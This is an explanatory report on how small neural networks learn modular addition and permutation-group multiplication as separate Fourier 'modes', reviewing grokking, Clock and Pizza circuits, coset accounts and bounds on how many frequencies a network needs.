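# Do neural networks learn general solutions as separate modes, and what limits how many they learn?

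## Training, modular addition and the question of modes

A mode is a distinct part of a neural network's learned solution that gives evidence about the correct answer by itself. The clearest examples come from small networks that learn addition modulo a prime, which is addition on a clock face with a prime number of hours. These networks tend to represent the numbers as points on a circle. They can wind the numbers round the circle in many ways. Each way is one mode, and any one of them would be enough to do the sum. In several well-known experiments, the trained network used four or five of the dozens possible, and researchers have not settled why.

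### How a network trains

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight slightly downhill, and repeats, often for thousands of steps. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Adam, the variant that most experiments on modular addition use, also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's slope.

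When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network scores each one and predicts the answer with the highest score. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for such tasks, converts the scores into probabilities (e to the power of each score, divided by the sum of these powers) and takes minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The loss depends only on the differences between scores. With 13 possible answers and equal scores, it is log 13, about 2.56. If the correct answer scores 5 higher than each of the others, its probability is 0.93 and the loss is 0.08. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of a wrong answer. As the margin grows, the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

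Squared error adds up the squared distances between each output and its target, usually 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, so overshooting a target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this loss for addition modulo 23, with 368 of the 529 possible pairs for training and the other 161 held out.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by fitting them one by one, and still fail on everything else. Its weights are then a memorising solution. In a generalising solution, the weights carry out the rule, so the network also gives correct answers on examples held out of training. Experimenters hold examples out to tell the two apart. Sometimes a network does well on the held-out examples only long after it has fitted the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this late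 success its name. In one of its experiments, a small network learning division modulo 97 fitted the training half of the examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

Much of the argument about modes depends on weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero during training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* describes the usual method, which multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), a factor slightly below 1, before each gradient step. Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent, this is exactly the same as adding (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖, the norm of the weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Under Adam the two methods differ, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno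 and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights with small gradients then shrink more than they would under direct decay.

The strength of weight decay can determine which kind of solution a network learns. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs in a modular addition task, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training answers, including the random ones, but got none of the held-out pairs right. With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0001, it still fitted nearly all the training answers and also got nearly all the held-out pairs right. At 0.0005 it generalised but no longer fitted the random answers, and at 0.001 training did not converge. Other set-ups generalise without weight decay, so these thresholds are specific to this network and task.

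### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 13, the inputs a and b run from 0 to 12, which gives 169 possible pairs, and 9 + 7 = 16 leaves a remainder of 3. The network receives each number as a symbol, typically a list of 13 entries with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. This encoding places 7 no nearer to 8 than to 2, so any order among the numbers in the trained weights must come from the training examples.

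The numbers 0 to 12 can be placed evenly round a circle, so that each step is a thirteenth of a full turn, about 27.7°. The number 9 is then at 249.2° and 7 is at 193.8°. Adding these angles gives 443.1°, which is one full turn plus 83.1°, the position of 3. Adding angles gives the remainder after division by 13 because a full turn returns to the same point.

The numbers can wind round the circle more than once. The frequency k is the whole number of times the inputs 0 to p−1 wind round it, so when p = 13, each step from one number to the next is k thirteenths of a turn. Adding two numbers still corresponds to adding their rotations, as these positions show (in thirteenths of a turn, dropping full turns).

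| Frequency k | Position of 9 | Position of 7 | Total turn | Position of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

To pick an answer, the network must compare the total turn with the position of every candidate c. The cosine of the angle between them does this, which gives candidate c the score

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The score is 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns and lower otherwise. For 9 + 7 at frequency 1, the correct answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.885, and 9 and 10, the answers furthest from 3, score −0.97. At frequency 5, the correct answer still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.75, and the next-highest answers are 8 and 11, at 0.885 each. Either frequency alone ranks the correct answer first, but by only 0.115.

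When p is prime, every frequency k from 1 to (p−1)/2 would work this way. A wrong candidate could tie with the correct one only if k(a+b−c) were a multiple of p while a+b−c was not. That cannot happen, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and p cannot divide k, which is smaller than p. Ties can occur when the modulus is not prime. For example, modulo 12, frequency 4 gives the answers 0, 3, 6 and 9 the same score. The range stops at (p−1)/2 because k and p−k produce identical cosines and so count as one frequency. That leaves 6 frequencies for p = 13 and 56 for p = 113.

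All frequencies are equivalent in this task. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero k, modulo p, relabels the numbers but keeps all the sums true, and it turns frequency k into frequency 1. If a trained network uses some frequencies rather than others, the cause must be its random starting weights or the particular pairs in its training set.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer (the type of network behind large language models) did addition modulo 113 after learning it from 30% of the pairs. Its embedding, the table of learned vectors that stand for the input numbers, holds cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a handful of frequencies k. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity cos(x+y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and its counterpart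 for the sine. The output layer uses a similar identity to subtract the angle of each candidate c, which yields the score above, and adds up the scores from the different frequencies. These waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel at the wrong ones.

### Reading frequencies off the weights

A table of trained weights looks like noise until someone sorts it by frequency, and the tool for that is the discrete Fourier transform. Take one neuron and the p weights that connect it to the p input numbers, u₀ to u₍p−1₎. For each k, compute two sums over all the numbers x:

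A = Σ uₓ·cos(2πkx/p) and B = Σ uₓ·sin(2πkx/p).

The size √(A² + B²) measures how much of frequency k the weights contain, and the ratio of A to B fixes the phase, or where along the circle the wave peaks. If the 13 weights of a neuron follow cos(2π·5x/13) exactly, then A is 6.5 at frequency 5, and A and B are both zero at every other frequency. Random weights contain a little of every frequency. The transform turns the 13 weights into one average and six pairs of sums, and loses no information.

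Nanda and colleagues applied it to their network's embedding and found noticeable amounts of only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found four frequencies out of 33 (4, 5, 7 and 26) in a network of 24 neurons for addition modulo 67. There was "nothing magical" about these four, since other training runs settled on other variants. In 2026, Sager and colleagues still summarise the standard solution as rotation at "a few frequencies".

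Networks can also learn many modes, however. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 neurons on all the pairs for addition modulo 23, with none held out. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. A wide network with a small modulus can apparently use every available mode, so an explanation of why networks learn few modes must also account for when they learn many.

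### Why a few modes and not all?

The Fourier transform alone cannot show that a network learns separate modes that each work independently, because it splits any list of weights into frequencies, even a random one. Most frequencies turn out to be nearly absent, which is better evidence, but the remaining ones may still depend on each other. If they do work independently, we still need to explain why training stops at a few, since every frequency would help to identify the answer and a network could conceivably learn each of the 56 a little. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that Fourier features can represent modular addition, but this doesn't mean that training has to find them.

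Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, argued about this in a public dialogue on the forum LessWrong, which the index of GreaterWrong (2023), another site for reading the forum, dates to 29 October 2023. Vaintrob had been running modular addition experiments with Nina Rimsky. (In most of their networks held-out accuracy shot up before training accuracy had reached 50%, so few of these were cases of grokking in Power and colleagues' sense.)

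A circuit is the set of weights and activations that together carry out one computation. Vaintrob claimed that a circuit forms slowly, then quickly, then stops growing, and thought this hardly needed explaining. Early in training, the pushes towards different possible circuits are noisy and mostly cancel. Once one circuit has begun to form, there is a clear direction in which the loss falls, so the circuit grows, which makes the direction clearer still. Hänni replied with the case of memorisation. If a network has more weights than training examples, a single step can lower the loss on almost all the examples at once, without learning one at the expense of another. Vaintrob accepted this and saw that it was also a problem for the account of modes, because if a network can memorise many examples at once, it is not obvious why it could not learn many modes at once.

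A network may learn only some of the possible modes because its embedding lacks room for more. Each mode takes up two coordinates of the embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Unless modes overlap, the number of modes is therefore at most half the embedding width, which is the number of coordinates in the vector for each input number. Vaintrob and Rimsky mostly used embeddings too narrow to fit all the modes. But Nanda and colleagues' network had an embedding width of 128, enough for 64 modes, and it used only five of the 56 that exist.

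For networks like that one, Vaintrob proposed a different reason, that regularisation limits how many modes can be fully learned and that partially learned modes do much worse on the loss. Regularisation here means weight decay and anything else that favours small weights, such as starting from small weights and stopping at the first good solution within reach. A fully learned mode has grown to its stable final strength and matters for the loss, while a partially learned mode is present above chance level but well below that strength. On this view, a network with limited total weight gets a lower loss from five modes at full strength than from fifty at a tenth of it.

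Vaintrob immediately called the argument "a bit circular", and it is. It requires the benefit of a mode to grow faster than the share of the budget it uses, at least up to some point, which is the claim about half-formed circuits that Vaintrob started from. If the benefit grew only in proportion to that share, fifty weak modes would do as well as five strong ones, and a limited budget would be no reason to prefer the five. Vaintrob believed that mathematical models support the claim of faster growth, and cited a result for squared error known as *Droplets of good representations*, but conceded that the claim should perhaps not count as obvious.

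The pattern was easy to produce. Vaintrob plotted the loss for each mode during training in one of the runs with Rimsky. Five modes pulled ahead very early and kept gaining, while the rest levelled off at a baseline where they had no effect on the loss. The embedding in that run had room for up to twelve modes. Vaintrob reported similar plots from networks with room for every mode, so crowding can't be the whole explanation. These results don't establish regularisation as the cause, since any process in which an early lead helps a mode gain further could produce the same curves.

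## What counts as a separate mode

The five curves that pulled ahead in Vaintrob's plot could come from five separate modes or from a single computation that mixes five frequencies. Whether the five count as separate parts of the solution depends on which of three meanings of "separate" is used.

Modes have separate planes if each occupies its own pair of directions in the network's internal vectors. They have separate neurons if each neuron or group of neurons serves only one mode. They have separate functions if the others still point to the correct answer after an experimenter removes one. A network can have one kind of separateness without the others. Two modes may lie in different planes of the embedding while the same neurons take input from both, and a group of neurons that serves one mode may give poor answers without help from another group.

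The use of "mode" in this report is closest to the one in physics, where a mode is one of the pure vibrations that add up to the motion of a string. The word has two other common uses. In statistics, it means a peak of a probability distribution. In deep learning, it often means a minimum of the loss, as in research on "mode connectivity", which looks for paths of low loss between two trained networks. Such a minimum is a complete set of weights, and it can contain several modes in the sense used here.

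### Looking for circles

The test for separate planes applies the Fourier transform to the embedding, using the whole vector for each number x instead of a single weight uₓ. The sums A and B for frequency k are then vectors that span the plane of that frequency. The embedding's component at frequency k is (2/p)·(A·cos(2πkx/p) + B·sin(2πkx/p)), which traces an ellipse as x varies. The ellipse is a circle if A and B are equally long and at right angles.

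A circle alone is weak evidence of a separate mode. Random vectors with 128 coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length, so even an untrained embedding of that width gives a fairly good circle at every frequency. The size of the circles is better evidence, and only six stood out as large in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

Researchers can also find the circles without choosing a frequency first, by using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which the embedding vectors vary most. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. In one network, the six leading directions paired up into three circles, with frequencies 3, 15 and 17. But among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had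 leading components that were almost pure waves, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others showed lines or looping three-dimensional curves.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced such loops to plotting components of different frequencies against each other. In a network for addition modulo 91, the first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, but plotting the first against the third, which had frequency 8, gave a looping curve. Both planes existed, and the plot had taken one axis from each. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues scored each component by itself, and a component with a single frequency passes that test regardless of what it is plotted against. So the components that failed must mix frequencies,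 possibly because principal component analysis cannot separate two circles of nearly equal size.

### Sorting the neurons

To test for separate neurons, Nanda and colleagues recorded the output of all 512 neurons on every pair (a, b) and tried to reproduce each neuron's output from the sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products. One frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in 433 neurons, and the other 79 fit less well. They grouped the 433 neurons by frequency and checked what each group contributes to the scores. The 44 neurons of frequency 14, for example, affect the scores almost entirely through a sine and a cosine of that frequency. The whole map from neurons to scores reduces to ten directions, two for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%.

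Other researchers sort neurons by their weights. Wang and colleagues define a neuron's dominant frequency as the frequency with the largest Fourier coefficient, and its sparsity as that frequency's share of the total power, excluding the constant term. Sparsity is 1 for a pure wave and, with p = 13, 1/6 for weights that contain equal amounts of all six frequencies. The inverse participation ratio, which He and colleagues use, is a similar measure of concentration.

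A group of neurons that share a frequency is the natural unit to count as a mode. In the model that McCracken and colleagues fit to their networks, a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave of the same frequency in b, each with a fixed phase. Its output weights favour one fixed answer, so a single neuron cannot favour the correct answer for every pair of inputs. Neurons with the same frequency and different phases can do this together, because their contributions add up to a wave that peaks at a + b.

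Some neurons carry several frequencies. In about a quarter of their runs modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combine multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. In the run where they tried deleting a whole group of four such neurons, the accuracy hardly changed. Neurons in narrow layers also tend to carry a small amount of a second frequency, which shrinks as the layer grows from 512 to 16,384 neurons. How separate the frequencies are in the weights therefore depends on the layer's width.

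### Removing modes

Removing a mode is the most direct way to find out what it does. Nanda and colleagues ran their network on all 113 × 113 pairs and took a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the scores to express them as a sum of waves in a and b. They then computed two altered losses.

For the restricted loss, they kept the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, set everything else to zero and measured the loss again. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing these few frequencies should barely affect a memorising solution, because it should be spread over a great many waves, but a generalising solution built on them should stop working.

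The finished network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been noise that slightly hurt performance. When they cut the ten key directions out of the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (log 113) that comes from giving all 113 answers equal scores.

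These results are strong evidence that five frequencies together account for all of the network's useful computation, but weaker evidence that each works without the others. The scores are a sum, so removing one term after the sum is computed cannot change the other terms. The loss also starts at only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it may rise significantly while every answer stays correct.

Restricted loss has another limit as a way to track training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. A frequency that grew and then disappeared during training would not be among the key frequencies, so restricted loss would discard it along with the noise.

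Zhong and colleagues intervened earlier in the computation. They replaced the embedding with its projection onto selected principal components, so that the later layers received only some of the circles. With one circle, one of their networks answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 1.7% for guessing. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. A second network, which had a different attention layer, answered every pair correctly with three. So a single mode carries evidence by itself, even when the later layers don't receive the others. But in the first network it was far from enough, because of how that network adds.

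### Clock and Pizza

Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each input position contributes to later computation. Normally these shares depend on the inputs, which lets the layer multiply one function of the inputs by another. Zhong and colleagues compared such a network with one whose shares were constant, so its attention layer could only add the two input embeddings. They concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

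*The Clock and the Pizza* calls the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock. This method relies on multiplication and gives the correct answer the same score for every pair of inputs.

The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum modulo p have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the answer. A midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, and the network has to treat the two sides alike. Absolute values do this, and layers of ordinary neurons compute them easily. If t is the midpoint's angle, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which is the same on both sides and varies with the full sum a + b. The resulting score is approximately

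|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The first factor, which the Clock's score lacks, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction gives little information. The table gives the correct answer's score for three pairs that all sum to 3 with p = 13.

| Pair | Clock, any frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
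| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 7 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Frequency 2 gives a strong signal on 11 + 5, where frequency 1 gives almost none. Pizza modes therefore depend on each other, unlike Clock modes. Each Pizza mode gives a usable signal on most pairs but not all, so the network needs several to have at least one strong signal for every pair.

The Pizza formula fits the network with constant attention well. When only one circle was left in the embedding, the Pizza score explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock score. Zhong and colleagues also measured "distance irrelevance", which is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza, and it was 0.17 with constant attention and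 0.85 with ordinary attention. They then trained networks with attention at various points between the two kinds. Networks closer to constant attention learned Pizzas, and those closer to ordinary attention learned Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved toward ordinary attention as the networks became wider. Some networks near it may use a Clock at one frequency and a Pizza at another.

The same study complicates counting each plane as a separate mode. Each of the three circles in the constant-attention network had a companion circle with twice its frequency. The companion produced output at the original frequency and was strongest on the pairs where the original was weak. The companions mattered little, since they got only 16.7% of the pairs right by themselves. But counting planes in the embedding would give six modes, while counting frequencies in the scores would give three.

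If a mode is one frequency, a Clock and a Pizza at frequency 17 are two possible circuits for the same mode. Both start from the same circle and contribute to the scores along the same two directions.

### Are they one algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that even the difference between the circuits is superficial. In the earlier example of 9 + 7 modulo 13, frequency 1 barely separates the answer, 3, from 2 and 4, and frequency 5 barely separates it from 8 and 11. They call the sets {2, 3, 4} and {3, 8, 11} approximate cosets, and only 3 is in both. They argue that all the networks find the answer by intersecting approximate cosets from a few frequencies, and compare this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91.

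They tested the neuron model behind this account in plain networks and transformers of one to four layers, over wide ranges of learning rate and weight decay. In the first layer, the sum of one wave in a and one in b closely fitted the neurons' inputs in every setting. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of settings when they replaced the neurons with their fitted waves. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had used products of waves for the first layer too, but they fitted the neurons' outputs, after a step that sets negative values to zero. That step creates products from sums, so the two fits conflict less than they seem to.

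In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated all neurons of one frequency as a unit and studied the shape that their inputs form over all pairs (a, b). They proved that only two shapes are possible under their neuron model. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, the points fill a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and take up four dimensions. A pure Clock would produce a circle at this stage, which the theorem rules out.

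They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza, and found the disc in both. They then trained hundreds of networks of each kind and recorded which pair (a, b) excites each neuron most. With either type of attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two types were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from a plain network that receives the two embeddings side by side and forms a torus. They also counted the holes in the shapes over 100 training runs for each design and depth, and the results were nearly the same for the two types of attention.

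The evidence against two unrelated algorithms is strong, but networks with the two types of attention still differ in several ways. All the distances above are statistically significant. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how sensitive a score is to each of the two embeddings. On that measure, the two types were 0.78 apart, more than half the distances of 1.24 and 1.35 that separated them from the torus network. Some first-layer neurons under ordinary attention also add a wave in a + b, the signature of a Clock, to the usual sum of waves. The networks with ordinary attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the others, so attention may not explain every difference or similarity.

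Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues state the conclusion more mildly in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They say both designs contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later in the network. Whether the designs count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. The number of modes is the same either way, because researchers on both sides count frequencies.

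### Where the Fourier basis comes from

Most frequencies turned out to be nearly absent, and principal component analysis finds the same circles without assuming waves. These results partly answer the objection that researchers find frequencies because they sort by frequency. They don't explain why training would favour dividing up the weights this way.

Wang and colleagues use the training data to derive what counts as a separate mode. They take a two-layer network with small starting weights and expand the gradient in powers of the weights. The lowest-order terms depend on how often each answer occurs with each value of input a alone, or of input b alone. In modular addition, every answer is equally common for every value of a, so these terms cancel. The next terms depend on the joint statistics, meaning how often each value of b occurs with each answer when a is fixed.

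For a fixed a, each b has exactly one answer, b + a, so the table of joint statistics is a shift matrix, which moves every entry of a list along by a places. Its eigenvectors are the lists that the shift only multiplies by a number. If a shift of one place multiplies a list q by ω, then q(y+1) = ω·q(y). After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ωᵖ = 1, and the only solutions are the waves e^(2πiky/p). These are the Fourier waves, derived here without assuming them. Longer shifts repeat the single shift, so they share this full set of eigenvectors.

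Let u, v and w be a neuron's weights from a, from b and to the answers, and let ûₖ, v̂ₖ and ŵₖ be their Fourier coefficients at frequency k. The training equation for the first is then approximately

dûₖ/dt = C·ŵₖ·v̂ₖ* − λûₖ,

where C is a constant, λ the strength of weight decay and * the complex conjugate. The equations for v̂ₖ and ŵₖ have the same form. No other frequency appears in them, so early in training each frequency in each neuron develops without regard to the rest. The data single out a plane for each frequency but no direction within it, which leaves the phase to the starting weights.

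Several checks support the derivation. The approximate gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true one. In a small test modulo 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations had correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of these. The terms that matter vanish if the neurons' response has no curvature at zero, and networks with either of two such responses generalised poorly. The method also predicts what neurons will learn for XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. The shared eigenvectors for this task form the Hadamard basis, whose vectors are lists of +1s and −1s, and neurons that concentrate on one of these vectors did appear during training.

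The derivation covers small weights, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training. It explains why the modes start out separate but does not show that they stay separate once the weights are large and the frequencies compete to lower the same loss.

### Permutation groups

The argument from shifts applies only to commutative operations, where order doesn't affect the result, and many operations aren't commutative. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅, in which combining two rearrangements gives another, and the result usually depends on their order. Networks can learn this operation too, but the parts of their solutions have been harder to identify.

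Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the parts are representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, from which all others can be built. In modular addition, there is one for each frequency k, which assigns to a the rotation by 2πka/p, plus a trivial one that ignores its input. On this view, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is highest when c = ab. For a rotation, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), twice the familiar score.

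Their main network for S₅ used two representations, sign and standard. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the remainder did not change the loss. The embeddings used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for sign and sixteen for standard. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, so on its own it can only narrow 120 candidates to 60. A mode in this wider sense can give evidence about the answer without being able to determine it.

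In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks for S₅ and S₆ and reported a different algorithm, built on subgroups. In S₅, the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a subgroup. Its cosets sort all 120 rearrangements into five sets of 24 according to where the first object ends up. A circuit can use such sets without multiplying any matrices. If b moves the object in place 1 to place 4, and a moves the object in place 4 to place 2, then doing b and then a moves the first object to place 2, which rules out four-fifths of the possible products.

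Much of the evidence for representations fits both accounts. Any function that depends only on where one object ends up lies, apart from a constant, entirely within the sixteen dimensions of the standard representation. Sorting rearrangements into even and odd also sorts them by the cosets of a subgroup. A network made of coset detectors would therefore pass the test of projecting its weights onto representations, and an analyst could read the matrix entries of ρ(ab) off its neurons. The two accounts disagree about how the neurons compute, and only a closer look at individual neurons can settle that. McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they had not tested the groups between modular addition and full permutation groups.

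*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses this task to study where the basis comes from. It trains networks on 40% of the S₅ table, following Stander and colleagues, and tries to compute before training where the network will end up. The computation uses only the multiplication table and the way the group permutes the inputs.

For modular addition, the symmetry of the task fixes a two-dimensional plane for each mode, so the count is mostly unambiguous. For S₅, it fixes larger blocks, some with sixteen or more dimensions, and several circuits can share one block. For example, S₅ has five subgroups that each keep one object in place. A network with a circuit for each of these subgroups would have one mode if we count by representation and five if we count by subgroup.

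## How many modes a correct answer needs

One mode is enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a small margin, as the example of 9 + 7 modulo 13 showed. With p = 59, the closest wrong answers are 1/59 of a turn from the correct one, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057, times the mode's strength (the number that multiplies the cosine). With p = 113, the margin is only about 0.0015 times the strength.

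A network can make up for a small margin with a very strong mode. With p = 59, reducing the cross-entropy loss to 0.01 requires a strength of about 935 for a single mode, but a total strength of only 8.5 when it is divided equally among all 29 frequencies.

Wang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer (a single layer of neurons between input and output) can add modulo p with any list of frequencies, even just one, if it has enough neurons and their phases are random. McCracken and colleagues report that training rarely produces networks with a single frequency, and only at the edge of the range of settings that work at all.

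### Why extra frequencies widen the margin

A wrong answer that is close to the correct one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. One of the transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza* used frequencies 3, 15 and 17 for addition modulo 59. The table gives the scores of the correct answer and of the closest wrong answer at each frequency, assuming the three modes have equal strength and follow the cosine formula exactly.

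| Answer | Frequency 3 | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 away from correct | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 4 away from correct | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| 7 away from correct | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The wrong answer with the highest total is the one 20 away from the correct answer. It scores almost as high as the correct answer at frequency 3 and fairly high at frequency 15, but close to zero at frequency 17. Its total is 1.94 and the correct answer's is 3, so the margin is 1.06, or 0.35 per frequency. The per-frequency figure is about sixty times the margin from a single frequency with the same total strength.

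If every frequency has strength 1, the margin can be at most slightly more than 1 per frequency. At any one frequency, the scores of all p answers add up to zero, because the answers are evenly spaced round the circle. The correct answer scores 1, so the p − 1 wrong answers average −1/(p − 1). Over m frequencies, the correct answer scores m and the wrong answers average −m/(p − 1). The highest wrong score is at least that average, so the margin is at most m·p/(p − 1).

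Reaching the limit requires all the wrong answers to have the same score. The scores then form a single spike on a flat background. The Fourier transform of a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, so only the full set of (p − 1)/2 frequencies at equal strengths can produce these scores. With p = 59, the 29 frequencies give a margin of 29.5, or 1.017 per frequency.

### How many are enough

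McCracken and colleagues calculate how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. Their model adds up m cosines of strength 1, so the correct answer scores m. They ask for a margin of more than δ per frequency, or δm in total, with probability at least ρ. For a modulus n, they derive the condition

m > (2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5, the second term in the numerator is zero, and for n = 59 the numerator is 8.16. A margin of 0.1 per frequency makes the denominator 2.45, so the condition is m > 3.3 and four frequencies are enough. With a margin of 0.5, the condition is m > 9.7, so ten are enough.

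The derivation treats the m frequencies, each divided by n, as one point in an m-dimensional cube. A wrong answer at distance d from the correct one scores almost as high if multiplying the point by d brings it close to a point with whole-number coordinates, because every cosine is then close to 1. McCracken and colleagues add up the volumes of the regions where this happens for some d, and require the total to be less than 1 − ρ. They state the result as a theorem but call the argument a heuristic because two steps are approximate. Replacing the cosine with a parabola overstates the margin, and using Stirling's formula for the volume of a ball understates the chance of success.

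The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the number of frequencies actually needed can be much lower. With p = 59, a given wrong answer comes within 0.3 of the correct one for 157 of the 24,389 ordered triples of frequencies. There are 29 possible distances between a wrong answer and the correct one, so at most 19% of triples fail. Three random frequencies therefore reach a margin of 0.1 per frequency at least 81% of the time, while the formula requires four frequencies to reach it half the time. The transformer with frequencies 3, 15 and 17 has a margin of 0.35 per frequency, for which the formula gives seven frequencies. For a margin of 0.9 per frequency, the formula gives more than 32 frequencies, but only 29 exist, and all 29 together exceed that margin.

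The number of frequencies needed grows only as fast as log n, where n is the modulus, because each extra frequency cuts by a roughly constant factor the chance that a particular wrong answer nearly ties with the correct one. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. At 0.1 per frequency, doubling the modulus adds 0.57 to the bound, so it rises from 3.3 for n = 59 to 7.0 for n = 4,999.

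To keep cross-entropy loss low, the total margin must also grow like log n, because the probabilities of all the wrong answers add up. McCracken and colleagues point out that a logarithmic number of frequencies, each adding a fixed amount to the margin, gives this growth.

The frequencies that trained networks learn are not quite random. In 100,000 training runs modulo 91, every frequency appeared about equally often overall, but 1 and 4 were less common when 2 was present. Frequencies related by doubling give a small margin together. With p = 13, for example, frequencies 1 and 2 give a margin of 0.55, while 1 and 5 give 1.31. So trained networks probably get somewhat larger margins than the random model predicts, at least when their modes are about equally strong.

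McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in trained networks. The moduli ranged from 3 to 4,999 for plain networks and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers with ordinary or constant attention, and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three designs, the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. For moduli 89 and 91, the average was about 4.5 frequencies, which matches log n. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula reduces to m > log n only for one choice of δ and ρ (0.156 and 0.5), and they say it is unclear which values describe a real network.

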